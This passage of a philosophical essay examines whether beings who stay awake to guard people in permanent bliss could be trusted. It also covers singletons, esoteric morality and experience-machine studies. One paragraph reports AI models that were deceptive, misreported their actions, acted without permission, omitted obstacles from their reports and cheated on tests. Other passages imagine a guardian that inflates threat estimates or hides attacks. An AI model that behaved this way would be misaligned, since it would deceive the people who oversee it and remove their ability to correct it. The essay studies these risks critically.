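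Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, argues that recognising one's own worth is good in itself, and that someone who respected every person except herself would be making a mistake. Suppose she sees a train full of passengers in a mirror and thinks they all deserve respect. It would be strange if she changed her mind about one of them after realising that the passenger was her. Schwitzgebel admits that this argument will not persuade a classical utilitarian, who would probably welcome a world full of delighted servants.

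His position allows for sacrifice. He thinks it is probably admirable for a soldier to die for a child, though not to save the child's left hand. He would even accept one superintelligent guardian without proper self-respect if it were the only way to save humanity. That exception covers a single guardian in an emergency, not a class that serves for ever. In *Humanlike*, a book draft from 2026, he argues that artificial beings with humanlike moral standing should be able and inclined to rebel if people mistreat them, an inclination few rulers would be comfortable giving to their army.

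### Can a joyful servant be free?

In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales (2024) argues that creating willing servants is an attack on their autonomy, their ability to govern themselves, even if they have almost nothing to complain about. The servants he describes enjoy their work, can leave whenever they like, and never have to do anything wrong. Nobody brainwashed them, because they have wanted to serve from the start. His argument challenges those who might accept a happy guardian provided nobody forced her to stay.

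Part of his reason is that their desires are copies of someone else's. Such a servant wants to vacuum only because her owner wants a clean floor. Bales compares her to the philosopher Thomas Hill's example of a deferential wife, who wears what her husband likes and invites the guests he prefers. The servant is worse off in this respect, since even the wife must have some wishes of her own.

This part of the argument applies less well to guardians. People in uniform bliss do not care about asteroids, so a guardian who cared only about what they cared about would not look for any. She has to want them to be safe whether or not they want it. In that respect she is more like a labrador, which Petersen uses to show that a desire can be an animal's own even though breeders put it there. Bales agrees that labradors are not servants in his sense, since they have many other desires and often want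 to fetch more than their owners want them to.

But Bales also objects that the servants' creators shaped them as tools and gave them desires they can't shed. He extends this objection even to beings who want to promote the good in general, whom he calls "mere hammers in the hands of morality". A guardian built to protect the greatest happiness would fit that description. His argument does leave room for a guardian who also loves music or gardening and could come to love them more, though her greater freedom would make her less reliable.

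Bales is not persuaded by Petersen's point that the servant would otherwise not exist. He argues that an act can be wrong without leaving anyone worse off, as when a husband secretly changes his wife's restaurant order because he thinks she should eat something healthier. He also cites Gregory Kavka's example of a couple who have a child only to sell it into slavery. Most people think this is wrong even if the child would rather be a slave than never have lived. The example is less decisive for happy guardians, because we naturally imagine the slave suffering. Schwitzgebel offers a case without suffering, in which parents give a child nine happy years and then, as they had always planned, kill it painlessly to save money. Even here, a hedonist can say that the parents should have let the child go on being happy.

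Bales says only that we ought not to create willing servants if all else is equal, and the survival of a civilisation might well make a difference. In *What's Wrong with Designing People to Serve?* (2019), Bartek Chomanski argues that making obedient servants with human-level intelligence is unethical, though he also concedes possible exceptions. According to Schwitzgebel, Chomanski objects that making them would be manipulative.

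### What a hedonist can say against happy guardians

A hedonist can appeal to self-respect or autonomy only as means to happiness. An article in Epoché Magazine (2024) argues that making such servants would exploit them, but notes that a utilitarian might even think it obligatory to create them. A hedonist can still question whether the guardians would really be happy, what resources they would need, and how well they would guard.

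A guardian at a constant 10 would have the same trouble noticing danger as anyone else in uniform bliss. If her happiness has to vary, she might average 9. This lowers the total only slightly, to 9,900, because only 100 of the 1,000 people need to be alert. The total is still higher than with machines.

Resources are a bigger problem. A guardian needs perception and foresight, and the blissful mind that uses the fewest resources has neither. If each guardian uses two places instead of one, the total is 800 × 10 + 100 × 9 = 8,900, well below the total with machines. In general, guardians who use *w* places each give a higher total than machines only if *n*(*wb* − *u*) is less than *mb*. With these figures, the limit is 1.4 places each.

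What the guardians enjoy matters as well. If they get their pleasure from repelling attacks, peace will bore them, and they will have a reason to provoke an enemy or leave a gate open. They should instead take pleasure in safety and feel slightly less of it when something looks wrong, which would make them examples of the happy, alert people Pearce describes.

The job might also end. Petersen says that if people stopped wearing clothes, we would owe his laundry-lovers some unnecessarily dirty ones. By the same reasoning, if we eliminated the last threat, we would owe the guardians a supply of false alarms. A hedonist would find it easier to rewire the guardians to enjoy something else, or to put them into bliss with everyone they had protected.

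## Who controls the guardians

A guardian strong enough to defeat an invader is also strong enough to rob the people it protects. Most societies deal with this danger through elections, courts, a free press and, if all else fails, revolt. These work only if people can notice bad treatment, object to it and remove whoever is responsible. People in uniform bliss can do none of this. If their guardian deleted half of them to make room for weapons, the rest would feel as happy as before, so a satisfaction survey would give the same result under a good or a bad guardian.

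They would therefore have to choose the right guardian before they entered bliss, or leave someone outside who could correct it.

### What a guardian has to be like

A guardian machine with no experiences has to care about happiness it can't feel, so it must rely on an indicator of pleasure, such as a pattern of activity in a brain or a program. The indicator may be wrong, and the machine may find a way to produce it that uses fewer resources. Tools that speed up software, for instance, often delete code whose results are never used. A simulated mind that repeats one blissful moment, with no input or output, looks like code of that kind. A guardian that judged programs only by their inputs and outputs could delete all such minds and count this as a gain in efficiency. A guardian that cared about the computation itself would avoid this mistake, but it would still need to know which computations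 feel good, and the minds in its care couldn't tell it if it was wrong.

A guardian who feels pleasure knows what she is protecting, but she also has a reason to leave her post to enjoy it herself. In the earlier world of 1,000 places, 100 guardians at −2 protect 900 people at 10. Suppose this world has a 0.1 per cent yearly risk of destruction, which would rise to 0.11 per cent if one guardian left to join the 900. If she lives as long as the world does, leaving raises her expected happiness from −2,000 to about 9,100 units and lowers everyone else's combined total by about 800,000. She will leave if she counts only her own happiness, but she will stay if she gives other people's happiness even a fiftieth of the weight she gives her own. The temptation grows with the number of guardians, because each one's absence then makes less difference.

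The guardian must also keep its goal for as long as there is anything to protect. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom, like Shulman, treats random copying errors as the easiest kind of value drift to prevent. Engineers could encrypt a machine's control system so that almost any accidental change would destroy the machine instead of altering its aims. Bostrom is less confident about preventing changes that come from learning, growing up, gaining new abilities or meeting new ideas. Preventing all of those might require a completely static society, with no experiments or enhancement, and he thinks such a "fossilized world" would be undesirable in itself. A hedonist might not mind, since uniform bliss is already static, but a guardian that never learns will eventually have to defend that bliss against an enemy that has kept learning.

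Finally, the guardian must not profit from the threat. In the earlier model of defence, the best share of resources to spend depends on *k*, the effectiveness of defence. Suppose *k* is 2, so the best share is 50 per cent, but a guardian that wants a bigger army reports that *k* is 5 and receives 80 per cent. Nobody in bliss can check the reported figure. The civilisation's expected total happiness falls by about 27 per cent, to slightly less than it would have had with no defence. Plato forbade his guardians to own property, which removes one motive for such a lie but leaves the love of power. Rewarding a guardian for every quiet year would also be risky, because it would have a reason to hide successful attacks.

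AI systems in use today would make poor guardians of people who could not check on them. In September 2026, the AI company OpenAI shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. It was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went ahead with tasks without asking permission, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, after resuming training with its models cut off from the internet, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports. The company's safety report, quoted at length in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, rates the new model about as well behaved as GPT-6 Astra on most tests, but it more often left known obstacles out of its reports and showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested.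 However, the security company Gray Swan found that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated to raise its score in only 0.8 per cent of cases across 25 scenarios, compared with 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. A low score is hard to interpret if a model can tell when it is being tested, though models do not always behave better in tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that often reasoned about the test obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. It also accepts that nobody can test a model in every situation, and that evidence about one generation may not be enough for the next. A guardian of the blissful would have to behave well for millions of years in situations nobody had tested, with nobody able to withdraw it if it did not.

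### Why markets may not protect happiness

If no single guardian is trustworthy enough, people might rely on institutions instead. Bostrom asks what kinds of laws and institutions could protect eudaemonic agents from more efficient competitors, such as the mindless outsourcers. He assumes for the sake of argument that agents who give up enjoyment are more efficient.

People could first try to stop such competitors from appearing. Bostrom thinks this would fail even with perfect copying, because some people alive today would gladly give up leisure and make many copies of themselves if they could. Their copies would come to dominate the population, and he sees no practical and ethical way to make these people disappear.

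The alternative is to let the competitors exist and rely on property rights. Happy people could then spend their own money on music and friendship while others worked without rest. Bostrom gives three reasons why a government should interfere, though this is not obvious because we don't normally tax investment to encourage people to enjoy themselves.

Property rights may not hold. Agents who have become immensely powerful could rob the eudaemonic ones through a coup, a series of small raids, or laws they persuade governments to pass. Each side might steal from the other, but he expects most of the wealth to go to the more productive side. Even perfect courts protect only what somebody already owns, so the unclaimed parts of the universe would go to whoever arrived first.

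The owners' values may also change. Suppose that in each generation a fraction *α* of eudaemonic agents, or of their offspring, lose their taste for enjoyment, while a fraction *β* of the other agents acquire it. If both kinds multiply equally fast, the eudaemonic share settles at *β*/(*α* + *β*). With invented rates of 1 per cent for *α* and 0.1 per cent for *β*, only about 9 per cent of the population would end up eudaemonic, even without any theft.

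Bostrom's remaining reason is that the survival of happy beings is a public good, which benefits everyone who cares about it whether or not they helped pay for it. A million people might all want happy beings to exist in the distant future, but each sees that one contribution will make almost no difference and spends the money on something else. The happy beings then disappear, although all million people would have preferred a world where everyone had paid into what he calls a "eudaemonics conservation fund".

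### Taxes that only a singleton could keep

Bostrom prefers to tax outsourcing and subsidise eudaemonic agents, the minds that keep their capacity for enjoyment. A ban would be the simplest remedy, but it would lose all the benefits of outsourcing. With a tax, people would still outsource the tasks where it brings the greatest returns, and the government would set the tax high enough for eudaemonic agents to thrive.

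Suppose outsourcers and eudaemonic agents each own 100 units. The outsourcers' wealth grows by 4 per cent a year. The eudaemonic agents' wealth grows by only 2 per cent, because these agents spend time enjoying themselves. If the government taxes 1 per cent of the outsourcers' wealth at the start of each year and gives it to the eudaemonic agents at the end of that year, both groups' wealth grows by 3 per cent a year. If the government instead banned outsourcing and gave the outsourcers' wealth to the eudaemonic agents, the eudaemonic agents would start with 200 units, but their wealth would grow by only 2 per cent a year. They would be richer than under the tax for about 71 years and poorer after that.

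The subsidy would need limits on reproduction. Digital minds could copy themselves almost instantly, and Bostrom points out that a guaranteed income for every copy would quickly bankrupt any welfare system. Even a civilisation that expanded in all directions at the speed of light could not keep up with a population that kept doubling.

A country that adopted the tax on its own would fall steadily behind a neighbour that allowed only outsourcers, and would then have to abandon the policy or risk conquest. Bostrom adds that a country that foresaw this might cut back on enjoyment long before any rival overtook it. He concludes that only a singleton could maintain the policy, because it would have no outside competitor to punish it for choosing happiness over growth.

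Bostrom considers whether happy agents might survive without a singleton. In a war over resources, alliances might include both happy agents and others, and advanced minds might be able to prove that they had permanently committed themselves to an ally. Some happy agents could bargain their way into the winning coalition and be safe from then on, because their allies would be unable to betray them. But this coalition would itself be a singleton, and Bostrom would rather create one directly than reach it through a destructive war.

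In his account, a singleton could be a democratic government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance or even a moral code that everyone shares and enforces, so it does not have to be a world state. It could leave most of its inhabitants' lives alone and step in only when something threatened its constitution.

Keeping order across a galaxy is harder. Bostrom suggests giving every coloniser a basic desire to obey the singleton's fundamental laws and to pass that desire on. One of these laws would require stricter checks on copies as technology improved, so that the chance of a defector would approach zero. That may not be enough while the number of copies is growing. If every probe makes two copies and each generation of checks halves the chance that a copy defects, the expected number of new defectors per generation stays the same. For that number to fall, the checks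 would have to improve faster than the probes multiply. Bostrom also accepts that a singleton could delay colonisation until it had the technology to keep control. A hedonist would lose some happiness to the delay, but probably only a tiny share of the total.

### Safety pacts

Bostrom suggests that individuals could also guard against value drift with a safety pact. Before modifying your own mind, you give agents you trust the power to undo the change if they believe it has altered you in a way you would not have approved of beforehand. A digital mind could appoint a copy of itself, which would watch the transformation and have a fixed period to reverse it.

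A pact would protect the man in Sotala's example, whom someone has rewired to love excruciating pain, because the overseer would go by what he thought before the rewiring rather than his present approval. It could also help someone who wanted to try permanent bliss without losing the chance to leave. After she had spent a year in it, her unaltered copy would decide whether this was what she had wanted.

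The copy would have to stay out of bliss for that year, so it would face the same temptations as any other guardian. After the year ended, nobody could bring the original back. If the arrangement were permanent, every blissful person would need a copy that never entered bliss, and half of all minds would be guardians. One overseer could look after many people, but it would know each of them less well and have more power.

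Overseers might also accept a harmful change if it happens gradually. Suppose a guardian changes itself 100 times, and each change reduces the weight it gives to other people's happiness by 1 per cent. If each overseer is a copy from just before the latest change, it may find the difference too small to matter. By the end, the guardian gives other people's happiness only 37 per cent of the original weight. Keeping the first copy as the overseer would solve this, but it may not understand what its far more capable descendant is doing.

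A copy of a guardian shares the original's flaws. Suppose three guardians watch one another, any two can overrule the third, and each has a 10 per cent chance of going bad. If they go bad independently, the chance that at least two do so is 2.8 per cent. If they are copies with the same hidden flaw, all three go bad together, so the chance is still 10 per cent. Guardians meant to check one another should therefore have different designs and histories, although this makes them more likely to disagree about what happiness is.

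### A mistake nobody could undo

Bostrom ends his paper by warning that the singleton he proposes would reduce some risks but could increase others, including the risk that an oppressive regime became "global and permanent". He therefore treats it as a separate question whether people should work towards one now.

A singleton is attractive because it has no competitors that could punish it for subsidising happiness, but this also means that nobody can punish it for cruelty. The better surveillance and lie detection that Bostrom thinks could help a singleton to form would also help a bad one to find its opponents. Past tyrannies have ended when the tyrant died, the army changed sides or a foreign power invaded. A singleton run by an ageless machine, with a loyal army and no foreign rivals, might never end.

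For a hedonist, creating a singleton is a gamble on aggregate happiness. Suppose that without one there is a 20 per cent chance that happiness survives, and that otherwise no sentient beings remain. A good singleton would make the survival of happiness certain, while a bad one would produce equally intense misery for just as long. Creating the singleton then gives the higher expected happiness if its chance of turning bad is below 40 per cent. If the misery could be ten times as intense as the happiness, the limit falls to about 7 per cent. Nobody has a reliable way to estimate that chance, and a maximiser who underestimated it could not undo the choice.

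### Rule by an informed few

Guardians may also have to decide how much to tell the people they protect. People who are happy but still alert might be less happy if they knew about every approaching danger, or about the calculations used to decide who goes on guard. A strict maximiser would then have a reason to keep them ignorant, as the rulers imagined by Dostoyevsky and Huxley do.

In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Henry Sidgwick, one of the founders of classical utilitarianism, divided society into "enlightened utilitarians", who can live by complicated rules that allow exceptions, and everyone else, who would do harm by trying to follow such rules. An enlightened utilitarian might rightly break a promise in secret when doing it openly would weaken trust in promises. Sidgwick saw that the view that secrecy can make an act right would be dangerous if widely known, so he concluded that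 utilitarians should keep fairly quiet about it.

Philosophers call a moral theory of this kind esoteric. Cholbi (2020), in *What's Wrong with Esoteric Morality*, defines a theory as esoteric if, supposing it is true, it gives some people sufficient reasons not to embrace it. Embracing a theory means believing it and relying on it in deciding what to do. On this definition, the true morality could give people a duty not to believe it.

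Bernard Williams condemned Sidgwick's view as "Government House utilitarianism". Government House was the usual name for a British colonial governor's residence, and the phrase suggests an elite that rules its colonial subjects by principles it would not explain to them. The objection is especially strong against guardians, because the people they rule might have no way to find out what the principles were.

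In *Secrecy in consequentialism*, de Lazari-Radek and Singer defend Sidgwick's view that it is sometimes right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly or to recommend in public. They argue that this follows if the consequences of an act decide whether it is right and publicity changes the consequences. They acknowledge that the view conflicts with those of Kant, Rawls, Scanlon and others, who hold that moral principles must be ones people can share. But as Brad Hooker notes in his reply, *Publicity in morality*, they accept that there are strong consequentialist reasons for being open in most circumstances.

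The economist Bryan Caplan thinks the argument undermines trust in utilitarians. In *Singer and the Noble Lie*, he asks why Singer moved from very demanding views about charity to a rough target of 10 per cent of income. He suspects that Singer softened the demand because stating the real one drives listeners away. If so, Caplan says, Singer would not even be a hypocrite, because utilitarianism puts no direct value on honesty. Caplan may be wrong about Singer's motives, since a modest target could be the best rule for real people to adopt. But the suspicion is hard to remove, because people can't take someone's assurances at face value once they know that person would deceive them for the greater good.

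In ordinary life, this loss of trust is a large part of the case for openness. Secrets come out, and the person who kept them loses the power to do good. A guardian of people in permanent bliss would not face this risk, because nobody would ever find out or care. De Lazari-Radek and Singer's reasons for openness in most circumstances might therefore carry little weight where guardians had the most power.

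There would still be one reason for openness, which is that guardians make mistakes and criticism helps to find them. If the people they protect can't criticise them, the guardians must rely on one another for correction, and that works only if their reports are honest. A guardian who believes in secret exceptions might falsify its reports for the greater good, and its colleagues would know this. A maximiser who wanted reliable guardians would therefore have good reason to make them honest with each other, even when a particular lie seemed useful.

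### The objection from tyranny

Libertarians object to anyone maximising a single sum on everyone's behalf. Individuals can trade and cooperate, and if they all agree to an arrangement, they presumably expect to gain from it. Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. A policy that makes some people worse off to raise the total will usually need force. Those who impose it will either be tyrants with enough power to crush resistance, or fail to deliver the promised gains. Libertarians argue that the sum leaves out the harm done by the tyranny, which is larger than the gain.

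They also doubt that a sum of happiness exists. Nobody has found a common scale for the happiness of two strangers, let alone for people, rats and digital minds over billions of years. If the rulers can't measure this sum, they can justify whatever they like by claiming to maximise it.

A hedonist can reply that fear, humiliation and violent death are unpleasant, so aggregate happiness already includes them. An honest maximiser would subtract the misery that enforcement causes and drop any policy that no longer came out ahead. If a calculation leaves out the secret police, that is a reason to correct it rather than to stop calculating. The difficulty of measuring happiness doesn't show that there is nothing to measure, and rough comparisons are often possible. Most people would agree that someone with severe burns is worse off than someone with a cold.

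This reply works well for short-lived policies but gives little protection when the future is long. Imagine 1,000 people who live at a happiness level of 5 and don't want to enter bliss. Forcing them in takes a century of war and repression, which lowers them and their descendants to −10. That is a loss of 15 units per person per year, or 1.5 million in all. Afterwards everyone is at 10, a gain of 5,000 units a year, which makes up for the loss after another 300 years. If a maximiser expected bliss to last a million years, the century of repression would barely affect its calculation.

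Adding up happiness protects people even less once the rulers can alter minds. A tyranny reduces happiness only because its victims suffer. If the guardians rewire everyone who objects, as the AI in "Welcome to Heaven" would, the suffering stops and the tyranny no longer reduces happiness. A libertarian would call this the most complete tyranny imaginable, but a hedonist would value it the same as freedom with the same pleasures. A libertarian who objects to it even when it works perfectly has to claim that ruling people against their will is bad in itself, whatever they feel afterwards.

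The practical version of the objection is that a guardian estimating the harm done by its own rule has an interest in a low figure, and it has silenced the people who could give a higher one. While people can still complain, their complaints are evidence of how much the policy hurts. A maximiser who wanted an accurate total would therefore have a reason to leave some people outside the bliss, free to check the guardian's estimates and strong enough to stop it. They would have to be numerous or well armed, so other people would need some way to monitor them.

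## What the wish for guardians shows about our values

A strict maximiser would leave some people outside the bliss as guardians only if doing so increased total happiness. Most people who like the idea probably have other reasons too. They may feel that something would be missing from a universe where nobody was awake, however happy everyone was. Most people may value more than happiness, but their wish for guardians is poor evidence of that, because a strict maximiser could want guardians too.

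### Why wanting defence proves so little

Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to defend whatever serves it. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips will guard its factories, because it would make fewer paperclips without them. This doesn't show that it values security for its own sake. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) describes drives towards self-protection and acquiring resources in goal-seeking systems. Bostrom later defended a general version, the instrumental convergence thesis, according to which sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same means.

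Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* uses decision theory to test Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis on rational agents with random desires. These agents tended to preserve their desires, as Bostrom expected, and to prefer choices that left less to chance. These are only tendencies, and an agent that wanted to be destroyed would have no use for a guard. But an agent that wants to be happy has reason to protect itself, because it must survive to feel happiness.

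To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a stranger is equally likely to be a hedonist or a pluralist (someone who thinks several different things are good in themselves). If 95 per cent of hedonists and 98 per cent of pluralists want guardians, learning that she wants them raises the chance that she is a pluralist from 50 per cent to only 50.8 per cent.

We would learn more from cases where hedonists and pluralists disagree. A hedonist would dismiss the guardian once the danger had passed, and would let it replace the people in its care with happier ones. Objecting to either reveals more about a person's values than asking for a guardian does.

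### A universe that is safe for ever

Suppose we knew for certain that nothing would ever threaten the 1,000 people in the earlier example, including enemies, asteroids and breakdowns in the machinery that keeps them in bliss. Each could live at a happiness of 10 for as long as the universe lasts, or stay awake at a happiness of 9. Should anyone stay awake?

A hedonist has to say that the last guardians should join everyone else in bliss, because a person who stays awake gives up 1 unit of happiness every year and protects nobody.

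Anyone who agrees with this wanted guardians only as a means. In the debate about "Welcome to Heaven", the commenter at the cliff edge took roughly this view when he said he would accept wireheading once everything worth doing would get done without him. But agreeing does not make someone a hedonist, because a person who thinks that what matters is getting what one wants could also agree, provided everybody wanted bliss.

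Someone who says yes values something besides happiness, and we can find out more by asking her how many people need to be awake. If one is enough, she seems to care that somebody knows what the universe is like. If she insists only on being awake herself, she probably regards knowledge as part of a good life for her and can leave others to their bliss. If she wants everyone awake, including those who would rather not be, she thinks bliss is a bad life even for people who prefer it, and her ideal guardian would have to keep them out of it by force.

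Valuing freedom is different from valuing being awake. Imagine people lying in bliss in a room with a door that they could open at any time but never do. In a perfectly safe universe, a hedonist would see no point in the door. If we still want the door, we value the freedom to leave even when nobody uses it.

A person could also be awake and free without being in contact with reality. She might live in a simulated city and make her own choices about a job and a garden that do not exist. If we think she would be missing something even if she were as happy as anyone outside, we value contact with reality for its own sake.

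These answers also need to include how much happiness people would give up to stay awake. If bliss provides 10 units of happiness a year, someone who would stay awake at 9 units but not at 5 values being awake in itself at between 1 and 5 units a year. She disagrees with the hedonist, but she would give the same advice as the hedonist whenever the difference in happiness was large.

One weakness of the test is that we may not be able to believe in perfect safety. A world without guardians might make us uneasy even after we accepted the physicists' proof, and we could mistake that unease for a love of truth or freedom.

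### Nozick's machine and its trustworthy owners

Nozick's experience machine is close to a test of this kind, because he took care that nobody would have to stay outside as a guardian. In 1974 he told readers to ignore "problems such as who will service the machines if everyone plugs in". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes a later version from his book *The Examined Life* (1989), in which "friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy" provide the machines.

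The machine can give you any experience you like, such as writing a great poem or loving someone and being loved in return. You plug in for life and forget that you have done so. This is much more attractive than uniform bliss, since your days are as varied and absorbing as you want. Refusing it therefore reveals more about our values than refusing to become hedonium.

Nozick expected most people to refuse, and he took this to show that they care about more than how their lives feel from the inside. Their refusal does not directly show that hedonism is false, because most people could be wrong about what is good for them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests treating the argument as an inference to the best explanation. On this version, the best explanation of why reality matters to so many people is that it really is valuable. The argument then fails if something else explains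 their refusals better.

In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, Yudkowsky (2007) recalls the futurist Greg Stock telling him that pills would soon imitate the joy of scientific discovery so well that real science could not compete. Yudkowsky agreed that this was possible and said he would make sure never to take them. He thinks a discovery has its full value only if it is genuine and somebody takes joy in it. He would see no value in a screensaver that made beautiful pictures in a closed room, so he would presumably find nothing to admire in Bostrom's society of unconscious machines.

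But he would be disturbed if people fell in love with mindless simulations, even if they never found out. He also cares whether people's situations result from their own efforts or from a hidden puppet master. A guardian that secretly arranged everyone's happiness would be such a puppet master, even if it kept them safe.

### Attachment to reality or to the familiar?

In 2010 Felipe De Brigard, then a philosophy graduate student, reversed Nozick's thought experiment. In his version, as described by The Chronicle of Higher Education, a man comes to your door, apologises for a mistake and explains that your entire life so far has been a computer program. He then asks whether you would like to be unplugged.

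De Brigard put different versions to groups of about 24 American students. In one, their real life was in a maximum-security prison, and 87 per cent chose to stay in the machine. In another, they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, and 50 per cent stayed. In a third, they were told only that life outside was nothing like the life they knew, and 59 per cent stayed. De Brigard concluded that people are reluctant to give up the life they have, whether or not it is real. Psychologists call this status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard also mentions risk aversion as a possible influence, and points out that people find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life.

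The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that only 13 per cent chose reality in the reversed story, but this figure comes from the version with the prison. Few people would choose a prison cell even if they valued reality highly. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, adds that De Brigard's design makes status quo bias favour the machine rather than removing the bias.

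In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) tried to reduce the bias on both sides. He first gave Nozick's original story to 79 students in New Zealand, and 66 of them (84 per cent) preferred reality. About a third of those who refused the machine gave reasons that the story ruled out, such as that the machine might not work properly. Some said they had responsibilities to other people. In a 2018 study by Guido Löhr, philosophers who chose reality said things like "I cannot ignore my husband and son". These people were still thinking as guardians, although in Nozick's story nobody needed one.

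Weijers then wrote a story about a stranger called Boris, who has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one of them permanently, and readers have to decide which would be best for him, ignoring the effects on anyone else. Of about 80 students, 55 per cent chose the machine.

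Support for the machine rose by about 40 percentage points between the original story and this one. In *There's No Place Like Home* (2019), a conference talk, Weijers attributes 16 of those points to removing distracting details, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 12 to giving the stranger a life already split between machine and reality. Status quo bias therefore seems to explain some of the refusals, but perhaps not most of them.

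Rowland objects that Boris would be much happier in the machine, so people could value reality and still think that so much extra pleasure outweighed it. To test this, Rowland told 81 people recruited online that Boris would be equally happy either way. This time 73 (90 per cent) said he should choose reality. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

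A hedonist would say the two lives are equally good, but Rowland's questionnaire did not offer that answer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this a serious flaw. Rowland replies that participants also had to explain their choice, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference. This partly answers the objection, although people may look for reasons to defend a choice they have just made.

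Comparisons between equally happy lives are also hard to interpret because nobody can be certain that only pleasure matters. Even someone nearly sure of hedonism should choose the real life if it is just as happy, in case reality matters. Rowland's result therefore shows that people think reality might matter, but not how much happiness they would give up for it. De Lazari-Radek and Singer raised a different doubt. A real life can do some good in the world, so people may be judging which life is morally better rather than which is better for the person living it.

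In his 2019 talk, Weijers reported newer results from American participants recruited online. He asked 140 of them whether they should accept a permanent place in a machine, and 42 per cent said yes. He asked another 101 the same question but added that all their family and friends had already moved into machines of their own, and 68 per cent said yes. Weijers concludes that relationships matter to people more than reality does. A hedonist can explain the results more simply, because a world without your family is less pleasant to live in.

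It is also debatable whether attachment to one's existing life is a bias. The philosopher Basil Smith argued in 2011 that people who refuse to switch are reasonably holding on to particular things they would lose, such as their friends and home. A guardian's job is largely to preserve what already exists, so much of our wish for guardians is irrational if it is irrational to prefer the people we have to equally happy strangers. If that preference is reasonable, we value something that a total of happiness leaves out.

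Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the machine with a pill in a 2018 study. While 29 per cent of participants had chosen the machine, 53 per cent chose the pill. The pill makes people feel wonderful without changing what they perceive, so someone who took it could still see that her house was on fire. Many people may object less to artificial pleasure than to no longer perceiving the world as it is.

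Philosophers are less willing to enter the machine than most of these groups. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* show that 13 per cent of 1,642 respondents in 2020 said they would enter it or leaned that way, and 77 per cent said they would not. The survey also asked what makes a life go well, and respondents could accept more than one answer. Of the 967 who responded, 13 per cent favoured hedonism or a similar view based on experience, 19 per cent the satisfaction of desires, and 53 per cent an objective list. Objective-list theories hold that several things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them.

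Bourget and Chalmers admit in *Editors' thoughts* that it might have been better to ask whether it is rational to enter the experience machine. They asked "would you enter?" because Nozick did, and left readers to fill in the details. A hedonist with small children could honestly answer no. Even someone who cared only about total happiness should usually stay outside, since she would do more good by persuading two other people to plug in than by plugging in herself. Philosophers may also have learned the expected answer from textbooks. Löhr found that their answers were only slightly more consistent than other people's across different versions of the story.

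Together, these studies suggest that most people care about reality, but many would trade it for enough pleasure or for the company of people they love. They do not show that people would want to stay awake in a safe universe no matter what they had to give up.

### Protecting happiness or protecting people

Suppose an asteroid threatens a planet of 1,000 people in bliss. Their guardian can either deflect the asteroid or let the people die painlessly and use the fuel it saves to create 1,001 equally happy people elsewhere. A strict maximiser would choose the second option, because it leaves one more happy person. Most of us would say that a guardian that did this had failed at its job.

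This reaction is much better evidence of what we value than the general wish for protection, because hedonism gives us no reason to react this way. It shows that we want the guardian to protect these particular people, and that we don't regard them as containers for happiness that it may replace with better ones.

Suppose the matter that supports one happy person could produce 1,000 times as much pleasure if it were turned into hedonium. The guardian would then have a reason to convert her, even if no asteroid threatened her. Conversion would kill her, and it makes little difference to her whether she is killed by her guardian or by an asteroid.

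Pearce thinks classical utilitarianism leads here. According to *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss*, the theory began as an ethic for legislators, who could make citizens' lives better or worse but could not replace citizens with a more efficient substance. Advanced technology would reveal what the theory had always implied. Even if that technology is thousands of years away, classical utilitarians could not put the matter off, because they don't discount future happiness. In a 2025 interview, Pearce said the theory would oblige a superintelligence to obliterate even a blissful civilisation.

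Pearce suggests that hedonium does not appeal to most people because they expect to lose themselves in it, so the intense bliss would not be theirs. Someone whose typical mood became much better, by contrast, would keep most of her memories and values. He is not sure that this difference matters morally. He points out that people rarely complain of losing their sense of self during an orgasm, and usually wish it would last longer. But they also expect to be themselves again afterwards, which nobody can expect after becoming hedonium.

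His compromise is to convert only matter outside the inhabited regions, which he calls theoretically inelegant but effective in practice. It would spare the civilisation he hopes for, but not necessarily human beings as they are now. In the interview he said there is no place for humanlike minds in the future and that archaic humans should be "reprogrammed or retired". He wants to protect blissful and intelligent successors, and people whose minds have changed enough to join them.

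A total utilitarian can reply that even a small reserve sacrifices a huge amount of happiness. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the inhabited regions use a billionth of all accessible matter and contain 10 trillion happy people. If turning that matter into hedonium would produce 1,000 times as much pleasure, sparing these people would give up as much happiness as almost 10 quadrillion more of them would enjoy. The loss looks small only when compared with what the rest of the universe could produce. A utilitarian who would not accept a loss of that size elsewhere has no reason to accept it here.

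The utilitarian might still accept the compromise for practical reasons, because people who expect to become hedonium will fight. If trying to convert everyone added more than about a one-in-a-billion chance that the whole project would fail, sparing the inhabited regions would produce more expected happiness. The compromise would then last only as long as the inhabitants could threaten the project. People in uniform bliss could not resist, so they would lose this protection on entering that state.

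Some utilitarians may change the theory so that pleasure counts only as part of a life with memories, plans and relationships. This would rule out hedonium made of disconnected moments, but it would still allow a guardian to replace one happy person with two happier ones. It is also hard to explain why pleasure must be part of a life to count if nothing except pleasure is good in itself.

### Working for other people's pleasure

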